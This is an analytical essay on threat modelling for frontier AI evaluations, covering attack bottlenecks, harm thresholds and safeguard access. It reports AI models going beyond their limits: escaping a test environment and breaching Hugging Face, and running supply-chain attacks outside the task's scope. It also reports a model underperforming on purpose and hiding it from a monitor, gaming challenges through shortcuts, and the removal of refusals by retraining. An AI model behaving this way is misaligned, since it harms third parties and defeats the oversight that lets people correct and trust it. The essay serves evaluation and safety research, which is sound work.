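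The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose one club in ten includes an engineer, and these clubs always get the software to work and find the camera. The other clubs never get the software to work, but they would find the camera 44% of the time if someone gave them working software. Averaged over all clubs, the chances for these two steps are still 10% and 50%. But the overall success rate is now 5%, because every club that completes the software also finds the camera. If a model enabled a third of the other clubs to write the software, the average for that step would rise to 40% as before, but overall success would rise to only 11.8%, or 2.3 times the original rate, because the clubs that needed the model are worse at finding the camera.

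Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply probabilities in this way to model cyberattacks. They point out that the product is correct if each probability is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier steps will complete the next one. Evaluators can easily measure the wrong probability. For example, if they give working software to a random sample of clubs, half will find the camera, but every club that would have got that far without an AI model would find it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages and doesn't vary the probabilities by type of attacker.

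The club may also have overlooked a second bottleneck. Suppose it needs permission from the aviation authority and has a 5% chance of getting it. The overall chance of success falls from 2.5% to 0.13%, and the model that helps with software raises it to 0.5%. That is still a fourfold increase, but the gain is less than 0.4 percentage points, while an evaluator who didn't know about the permit would expect a gain of 7.6 points. The evaluator could also underestimate the model. If the model is also good at filling in forms and raises the chance of a permit to 50%, it multiplies the overall chance of success by 40, but a test of the software step would show only a fourfold improvement.

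Meta's policy partly addresses this problem. It describes each threat scenario as "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If a model could uniquely enable that part, Meta would develop more scenarios to check whether other barriers remained. This guards against overestimating the danger when a model passes the test, but it wouldn't help with a model that fails the test and still removes a barrier elsewhere in the pathway.

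### Google DeepMind's cyber framework

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in real attacks. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued, and on a larger set of incident records. They chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and broke them into steps using a seven-phase scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The scheme starts with reconnaissance (studying the target) and weaponization (preparing the tools), and ends with the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

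Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a first list of bottlenecks from incident reports. To check it, they chose 13 attacks since 2010 that had done exceptional damage or could have, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat them. Each expert estimated the working days and expenses for every phase of two attacks, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. Two experts estimated each of seven attacks, while the other six were each estimated by one expert and reviewed by a second, who commented on the estimates. The team converted the working days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

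Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installation, in which the attacker gains lasting access to the target's system, was a bottleneck in only two and took 3%. A single case could greatly change the dollar averages. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

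A phase can take 10% of the resources even if the attacker would probably succeed at it. With seven phases, the average share is about 14%, so a phase can take a smaller share than average and still count as a bottleneck. Also, the total cost is the sum of the costs of each phase, while the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. If a model made a phase with 10% of the cost free, an attacker could mount 11% more attacks for the same money. If it guaranteed success at a step with a 10% chance, the attacker would succeed ten times as often.

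*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes these effects. It calls an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and an increase in each attack's chance of success "efficacy uplift", and it has a third category for attacks on larger or better-defended victims. Cost shares are a reasonable guide to volume uplift for skilled attackers, who would eventually get through every phase, but a poor guide to efficacy uplift for an amateur, who might never get past a phase that a Google expert finishes in a morning.

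All 13 attacks also got far enough to become well known, so the experts' estimates might understate how demanding a phase is if most attackers give up there. The experts received detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done in each phase, so their estimates probably leave out much of the work of planning the attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from a private library at Pattern Labs. Each challenge targeted one or more bottleneck skills, and the model could use up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 according to the paper's results section, but 12 according to the introduction. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The team judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

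Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that other evaluators had paid too little attention to how attackers avoid detection. They probably noticed this because they had to find tests for every phase of an attack. But they say the model's skill at staying hidden would matter mainly during installation and remote control of the compromised system. In the expert survey, these two phases took only about 10% of an attack's resources, so the model scored best on a skill that could save the survey's skilled attacker relatively little.

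Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used the method again but focused on the 12 hardest of the 50 challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the company's warning level. On two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved them the intended way. Google DeepMind had also commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish.

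### How finely to divide a pathway

Each of the 12 hard challenges tested a single bottleneck task, while the 13 new ones required a model to complete several stages in a row. Google DeepMind ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Under that rule, a model can solve every stage separately and still fail a challenge that combines them.

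For example, suppose a model succeeds at each of four stages 20% of the time. If each stage were a separate challenge, 50 attempts at each would almost certainly solve all four. But the model would complete all four in a row only 0.16% of the time, so even 200 attempts at the whole attack would have only a 27% chance of at least one success. An attacker who could save their progress after each stage would need about 20 attempts in total. The 13 challenges were also more realistic than the old ones in other ways, so joining the stages may explain only part of the difference in scores.

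Steps can also be difficult to join for reasons unrelated to multiplication. The balloon club's software might run perfectly on a desk, and its battery might last five hours in a warm room, so both would pass when tested separately. But at −50°C the battery might die before the software has sent anything useful.

Frontier models have since combined such steps outside a test environment. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment, used a previously unknown vulnerability, and moved across systems until they had compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. These weren't Google's models, so the incident doesn't contradict the Gemini 3 Pro result. But it is a strong reason to test whole sequences, because a good score on each separate step wouldn't have shown that a model could carry out the whole attack.

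Evaluators can't design a usable task from a pathway with too few steps. If a threat model has a step called "develop the weapon", they can't tell what participants should start with, which skill to test or what counts as finishing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Meta for not identifying the steps of its pathways precisely enough. It recommends event trees, which branch forward from each step to what might happen next, or fault trees, which work backward from the harm to its possible causes.

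Dividing a pathway into too many steps can hide the bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues draw on tests in which AI agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. If an attacker had a 90% chance of completing each step, no single step would look like an obstacle, but the attacker would complete the whole sequence only about 3% of the time.

Small errors in the estimates also compound. If the true chance at each step were 95%, the attacker would succeed 19% of the time, more than five times as often as at 90%. With only five steps, the same change would raise the result from 59% to 77%. This matters for methods such as the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), in which experts estimate how an AI model's test scores would change each part of a risk model, including the chances of success at different stages, and a computer simulation combines their estimates.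 Experts can think carefully about five probabilities, but they are likely to estimate 32 by habit, and errors in the same direction won't cancel out.

It makes sense to end a step where the actor could stop, check the result and hand it to someone else. Writing the club's software is a suitable step because another club could use the result, but writing the first half isn't, since nobody could tell whether it worked. Evaluators should then add at least one longer task that spans several steps. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend combining tests of narrow skills with tests of whole operations.

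How to score a partial success depends on the threat model. If a model completes 90% of a task correctly and fails at the end, a pass-or-fail test gives it zero. That score may be right if the threat is an AI system acting alone, but it could be badly misleading if the threat is a person using the model, because the person might be able to finish the task themselves. Gekker and colleagues suggest scoring the smaller parts of the task separately when the threat is a person using the model.

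### When experts disagree about the bottleneck

In biology, experts disagree about how much a lack of laboratory skill would hold an attacker back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes limited experimental skill as a significant barrier for non-experts, but also cites an analysis that calls this barrier overstated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can supply some of the practical knowledge that people usually get only from laboratory experience, and help with troubleshooting by video and audio. Romero-Severson and colleagues think there is a large gap between describing a dangerous design and carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise.

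These views are partly compatible, because they may concern different people or different techniques. External testers told Google DeepMind that Gemini 3 Pro might save technically trained users time but was of minimal use to less trained users and sometimes made things worse for them. Laboratory skill could be the bottleneck for less trained users, while trained users may mainly lack time.

Experts can also be wrong about where a particular actor will fail, as they were about growing cells in Hong and colleagues' trial. Evaluators who relied on their prediction might have built their main test around the wrong step.

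Access to equipment raises a different problem because a model can't supply a laboratory. It might still help someone find one to use, but a test that provides a laboratory would miss this. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of a RAND report, notes that limits on access to materials or information might stop individuals with few resources but not well-resourced groups.

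Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical threshold, so evaluators will have to rely partly on judgement for now. A threat model should therefore state who judged a step to be the bottleneck, which actor they had in mind and what evidence they used. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for cyberattacks. They report that all ten experts worked for Google, that the actor the experts had in mind was a Google colleague, and that six of the 13 attacks had only one initial estimate. Readers can then argue that experts who track criminal gangs would have given different answers.

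Google DeepMind gives a shorter account for its CBRN scenarios, saying that it used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own experts. A company may have good reason to keep a biological bottleneck secret, but it could still say how many experts agreed on it and whether any of them had watched a beginner attempt the step.

Evaluators can sometimes settle a dispute about the bottleneck during the test. If one expert thinks the balloon club will get stuck on the software and another thinks it will fail to find the camera, the evaluators can set a task that covers everything from the software to the camera's recovery. They would record where each team without a model gives up, then give that team whatever it needs to attempt the remaining steps. The comparison group would provide evidence about where the bottleneck is, as well as a baseline for measuring the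 model's help.

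## Specifying the size of the harm

Which step is the bottleneck depends on the size of the harm as well as on the actor. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, so the cult completed every step in a threat model of an attack that kills ten. If the threat model is of an attack that kills 500, the cult failed at the release. An evaluator using the first threat model could concentrate on whether an AI helps with chemistry, while one using the second would also have to test whether it helps with planning and operations.

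### What changes with the harm level

A localised poisoning and an outbreak that spreads from person to person could both come under the label "biological and chemical". An attacker who wants a poisoning to have more victims has to expose more people, while the toll of an outbreak depends mainly on how easily the disease spreads and how quickly health authorities respond. The two harms probably need different tests:

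| | Localised poisoning | Outbreak that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible actor | One person with little training | A trained scientist, or a group that includes one |
| Likely bottleneck | Reaching many people without being caught | Advanced laboratory work |
| What to test | Whether the model adds anything to what this person could easily find | Whether people with similar training do better on harmless laboratory tasks |

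Experts could dispute any of these entries, but few would give the same answers in both columns.

The baseline also changes with the size of the harm. People have poisoned each other for centuries without AI, so a model could answer every question about a small poisoning and still provide almost no uplift. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets OpenAI's capability thresholds, the company closely tracks a risk only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that the same actor couldn't have achieved it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021.

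The framework also pairs larger harms with more capable actors. Its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns novices who create known threats, which would make familiar kinds of terrorist attacks more frequent. The "Critical" threshold concerns an expert who develops a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or a model that does all the technical work itself. OpenAI says this could cause millions of deaths. A trial of undergraduates would be relevant to the "High" threshold but would provide little evidence about the "Critical" one.

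### The published figures

In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same figure for economic damage but described the number of people harmed only as "many individuals". The definition may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

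Lawmakers chose much lower figures. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The term covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition in its amended form, which became law in March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

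OpenAI now uses both scales. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law and European rules. The harms the framework covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI notes that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduces its thresholds without giving a figure for the size of the harm. Google distinguishes "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose severe risks, from "Tracked Capability Levels", at which it may pose significant risks.

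| Document | People | Money | Over what period | The AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated | Enables an outcome that was previously out of reach |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident | Materially contributes |
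| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, excluding share values | A single incident | Materially contributes |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, excluding share values | A single incident | Materially contributes |
| Google | "Significant" or "severe" harm | No figure given with these terms | Not stated | Substantially contributes |

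The Tokyo attack could meet one document's threshold and miss another's, because the documents count different harms. Its 14 deaths are well below the 50 in OpenAI's governance framework. Thousands of people also went to hospital, many with mild symptoms. Whether the attack would meet California's definition depends on how many of them had a "serious injury", a term that isn't in the law's list of definitions. It would meet the definition in OpenAI's older framework only if thousands of the injuries were grave.

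None of these documents adds up harm over a fixed period such as a year. If criminals used a model for 3,000 cyberattacks that cost $100 million each, the total would be $300 billion, but no single incident would reach California's $1 billion threshold. The total would be large enough for OpenAI's older definition, but OpenAI also requires a tracked risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable". A long series of attacks might not qualify, because banks and police would have time to respond.

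None of these definitions requires the AI to be the sole cause. Suppose an attack kills 60 people and would have killed 40 without a model's help. California's wording seems to cover all 60 deaths if the model's contribution was material, even though the model added only 20. The law does exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exclusion sets a baseline that shouldn't change when a competitor releases a better model.

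California's law also specifies what role the AI must play in the harm. Expert-level help to a human is enough for weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A test of whether a model makes human hackers more effective would therefore be relevant to OpenAI's cyber threshold but perhaps not to California's definition, even if the hackers did $2 billion of damage.

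### Severity bands in system safety

Safety engineers have long had to compare harms that they can't predict exactly. The US Department of Defense's standard for this work is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). Engineers assign each hazard to one of four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
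- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one day of work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: a lesser injury, or a loss below $100,000.

The standard also has criteria for environmental damage. Engineers then choose a probability level, from "frequent" to "improbable", and look up the combination in a matrix:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
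| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fault that could kill someone but has only a remote chance of occurring is a serious risk. So is a fault that frequently causes $200,000 of damage. The level of risk determines how senior an official must be to accept it.

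Bands are useful because people can often agree on a rough size when they can't agree on a number. If one expert thinks an attack would kill 2,000 people and another thinks 8,000, both estimates are in the thousands, and a company would probably need the same safeguards either way. Under the standard, numerical data on probability is preferable where engineers have it, but they can otherwise use verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible".

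The matrix has weaknesses that would matter for AI. In the standard's example figures, "remote" runs from one in a thousand to one in a million over a system's life, so one hazard can be nearly a thousand times as likely as another in the same cell. The top severity band has no upper limit, so it includes both one death and a million. That is tolerable for a vehicle, but to compare a poisoning with a pandemic, AI developers would need several more bands, such as tens, thousands and millions of deaths. The standard allows engineers to use their own categories with formal approval.

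MIL-STD-882E also makes an exception for software, because engineers rarely have the data to estimate how likely a particular function is to fail. They instead combine severity with the software's degree of control. Software that can cause an accident before anyone can intervene needs more thorough analysis and testing than software that only gives an operator information. An AI developer that can't estimate the probability of an attack could likewise require stronger evidence of safety when the possible harm is larger and when the model could carry out more of the attack alone.

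Most published AI definitions are precise about severity and vague about probability. California's sets a figure of 50 people but describes the probability of harming them only as a "foreseeable and material risk." In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) sets a lower damage threshold for more likely threats. He looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" likelihood of more than $10 billion. If nontrivial means 1% and substantial means 10%, both thresholds come to an average loss of $1 billion. Those percentages are only illustrative, and a reader who took nontrivial to mean 0.1% would include threats one-tenth as likely.

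### From a task result to a number of deaths

An uplift trial measures how many people complete a harmless task. No capability test measures deaths, so someone has to connect the test's result to the harm in the threat model.

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 beginners completed a task with the internet, and 35 of another 100 completed it with the internet and a model. An analyst who wanted to turn those 15 percentage points into deaths would need at least four assumptions, and the figures here are invented:

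1. Half of the gain carries over from volunteers doing a safe task to attackers doing the real one, which leaves 7.5 points.
2. An attacker who gets past this step has a 10% chance of completing all the others.
3. Two attackers a year make a serious attempt.
4. A successful attack kills 2,000 people.

The model would then cause 0.075 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.015 additional successful attacks a year, or about one every 67 years. At 2,000 deaths per successful attack, that is an average of 30 deaths a year. With the same trial result, the average would be 0.3 deaths a year if a successful attack killed 20 people, and 1,500 if it killed 100,000.

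Each assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all four were too low by that much, the estimate would be 81 times too low. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the plausible range would still run from about a ninth of the estimate to nine times it, or roughly 3 to 270 deaths a year. The trial adds further uncertainty, because with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 27 percentage points.

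The fourth assumption is especially fragile because attacks of the same kind can do vastly different amounts of harm. If 99 successful attacks in 100 kill ten people and the other kills 100,000, the average is about 1,000 deaths, though no attack kills close to that number. The harm also depends on how people respond. Karnofsky points out that if a model made fraud much easier, banks might improve their defences before the losses became very large. He therefore counts a threat only if it could do great damage despite such countermeasures.

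Analysts can avoid some of these estimates by starting from the harm. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its critical levels at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. If a model lacks those capabilities, Google doesn't have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. It still has to assume that it has found all the important ways a model could lead to harm, and that an attacker would need the capabilities it tests.

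This method also ties each rule-out to a level of harm. A company that has ruled out a larger harm can't assume it has ruled out a smaller one, because smaller harms generally require less capability. A model too weak to help anyone kill thousands might still help someone kill 60.

Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Evaluators could then base easier rule-out tests on skills that the limit eval requires. He acknowledges that a model could pass even the limit eval without materially increasing real-world risk. But nobody would have a practical way to check whether this was the case, so he suggests acting as if the danger were real.

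OpenAI also skipped the estimate of harm when it made its decision about its Astra model. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Evaluators can test for that ability. To judge whether it would lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, they would also need to know who could use the model this way, which systems those people would attack, and how quickly defenders would fix the flaws. OpenAI's framework covers the link between ability and damage in a few lines, which say that such a model could lead to catastrophe if someone hacked military or industrial systems.

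### Numbers and words

These gaps support the complaint that figures for harm give false precision. If an estimate of deaths could be wrong by a factor of nine, it seems odd to care whether the line is at 50 or 100. OpenAI's two frameworks make the complaint stronger. The older framework defines the harm as thousands of deaths, at least 40 times the governance framework's figure of 50, yet its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons describes the capability in almost exactly the same words as the governance framework's second tier.

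But the complaint confuses estimates with thresholds. A claim that a model will cause 30 deaths a year is an estimate, and stating it without a range would be misleading. California's threshold of 50, like a speed limit, is a choice, in this case about which harms deserve special attention. It can be a bad choice, but it can't be falsely precise.

People who prefer words to numbers still have to choose a size, because they can't select scenarios for a "catastrophic" harm without some idea of how large it is. A single death is catastrophic in MIL-STD-882E, while California's definition requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An engineer and a legislator could agree that a company should prevent catastrophic accidents without noticing that they meant different things. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Stating a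 number would let outsiders see part of that judgement and object to it, though the judgement would still be subjective.

OpenAI's figures also let readers question its decision to prioritise biological tests over chemical ones. Its reason is that biological threats are potentially more severe, which makes sense if the concern is thousands or millions of deaths. OpenAI gives the same reason in its governance framework, but it is harder to defend for a harm level of 50, which a chemical attack could also exceed. OpenAI may still be right to put more effort into the largest harms, and it says it builds safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. Readers would have had no basis for raising the question if OpenAI had written "severe" in one document and "catastrophic" in the other, with no figures.

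For most threat models, a rough range would be enough. Given "thousands of deaths from one attack", evaluators know which scenarios to consider, and nobody has to claim they can distinguish 2,000 deaths from 3,000. The developer should also explain why it chose that range rather than the one below, because a model can pass every test for the larger harm and still pose a danger of the smaller one.

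## Stating the assumed model access and safeguards

Evaluators can agree on the actor, the pathway and the size of the harm and still get opposite results from the same model if they assume different levels of access to it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it on a set of long questions about biological threats, and it scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy they had retrained scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Someone using the model as released would get the first result, but someone with the money and skill to retrain it could get the second.

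### Five kinds of access

Most people use a model as a public product. The developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests and usually adds classifiers that block harmful exchanges. The developer can also monitor conversations and close accounts.

Developers loosen safeguards for some customers after vetting them. A security company, for example, may need help that the public product refuses. In plans from 2024, Anthropic said it would judge such partners on their trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use was. For testing, developers also keep research versions trained not to refuse, often called "helpful-only".

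If the weights are downloadable, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model and run it without the developer's classifiers. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do much the same, but few actors could steal them. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers. If a threat model includes such an insider and the company relies on that standard, evaluators should assume the insider can get the weights.

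| Access | How to test it | What a low result supports | What a high result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use it as a customer would, with every safeguard on | This actor probably can't get the help from the current product | This actor can get the help today |
| Vetted-customer version | Use the looser safeguards, and test the vetting separately | The looser safeguards add little risk | An approved customer, or someone using that customer's account, could get the help |
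| Research version without refusals | Switch off the classifiers and elicit as strongly as possible | The model probably lacks the capability | The model has the capability, so safety depends on safeguards |
| Downloadable weights | Retrain the model with the actor's assumed skill and budget | Release gives little help to actors up to that budget | Anyone with that budget could keep the capability permanently |
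| Stolen weights | Retrain it in the same way, for actors who could steal and run it | Theft would add little to this risk | The developer's security has to stop these actors |

Evaluators also have to state which tools the actor has, how much computing they can afford and how hard they will try. The computing budget alone can reverse a result. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the fastest run cost about $50, so it probably used around 20 million tokens. Almost any attacker could afford $168, but an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million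 tokens would probably have reported that the model couldn't take control of the network.

Elicitation also relies on the model doing its best. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers told the model to do badly on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms by choice, but OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did.

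### What the model can do and what an actor can get

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first measures the full extent of a model's capabilities. It then separately judges how likely severe harm would be in deployment, using threat models that account for the company's safeguards.

Suppose that 10% of beginners complete a proxy task with the internet, and 30% complete it with a research version of a model that never refuses. The model's uplift is 20 percentage points. If the public product's safeguards stop 95% of beginners from getting that help, about 11% would complete the task with the product, an uplift of one point. If a group more experienced with AI got past the safeguards 60% of the time, its uplift would be 12 points.

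The one-point gain measures how much the public product helps beginners, so it doesn't show that the model itself is harmless. If someone stole the weights, the model could give beginners the 20-point gain, which they couldn't get from the public product.

It is easy to make the company's mistake when a model refuses questions. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, or 63%, well below the company's threshold of 80%. But it had refused many of the others or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all such responses as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%. Leaving refused questions out of the score, as SecureBio does, would also put Astra above the threshold, at about 86% if those 16 were the only ones left out.

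The two corrections can also produce different scores. If a model refused 40 of the 60 questions and got ten of the other 20 right, its score would be 17% uncorrected, 50% by SecureBio's method and 83% by OpenAI's. The 83% is above the threshold, but nobody would know whether the model could have answered the 40 questions it refused.

Testing a research version of the model avoids most of this uncertainty, and OpenAI used one for its harder biological tests. But the research version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

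To find out what an actor can get from the deployed system, evaluators have to test its safeguards too and state how many attempts the actor can make. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts will probably get past a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts. A developer that monitors its product may close the account long before then, but it can't do that to someone running a downloaded copy of the model.

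According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system that AISI had tested by late 2025 remained vulnerable to some kind of safeguard bypass. But the time AISI's specialists needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That delay might stop a casual user but barely hinder a funded team, so a claim that safeguards work should also specify the actor.

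### The gpt-oss study

Before gpt-oss, developers typically estimated the risk of releasing an open-weight model by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI point out that this tests only the released version, which determined attackers can retrain.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good facilities for retraining models, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps $1 million or more, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using the company's own best training methods. They made a version of the model that almost never refused requests, and trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

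Training made the model much better at biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. In SecureBio's tests, the two models were about equal on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold.

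The cyber training had little effect. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

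OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model hadn't reached "High" in either area. The result is good evidence about the attacker OpenAI described but weaker evidence about a state, which could spend far more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools. They also didn't retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

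A threat model for open weights has to describe both the person who modifies the model and the person who uses it, because one person can retrain a model and publish the result for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already done this with many open models. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns novices, who couldn't retrain a model as in this study but could use one that someone else had retrained. OpenAI described the person who modifies the model in detail. No novices took part in the tests, so the results indicate how much knowledge the retrained model has, and only indirectly how much a novice would gain from it.

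Wallace and colleagues also asked how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They hadn't retrained the other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But they warn that developers who rely on this kind of comparison can approve a series of small steps towards a dangerous model. A fixed baseline, such as Anthropic's 2023 models, would avoid this problem.

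### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

In September 2026 AISI published results from simulated cyber tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks were outside the scope of the task, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

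Under those conditions, Astra exceeded its task more often than the older models did. In its account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI distinguishes malicious use by people from unauthorised actions by the model. AISI's 29.2% figure is about the model's own actions. Nobody asked for a supply-chain attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often a criminal who asked for one would succeed.

This rate also doesn't describe the public product. Estimating the public rate would require knowing what share of these attacks the classifiers would have stopped. If they had stopped 95%, the rate would fall to about 1.5%, and if they had stopped half, it would fall to 14.6%. The rate also depends on how the task was set up. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which few ordinary users would do.

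The instructions and supervision also affected what Astra did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still attacked simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have refused permission. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI still thinks Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

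OpenAI's own test reversed the ranking of the two models. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Neither result came from a model with its usual protections, so they can't explain the reversal. OpenAI had based its test on lessons from the Hugging Face incident and gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. The difference in tasks may explain the reversal, and readers can't predict Astra's behaviour from the words "safeguards off" alone.

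A test can also be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. In cyber tests in July 2026, AISI gave models live internet access and disabled the classifiers. OpenAI says the internet access brought conditions closer to those of a human attacker. Most attackers, however, would have to deal with the classifiers. AISI says that this combination doesn't reflect how the public accesses such models.

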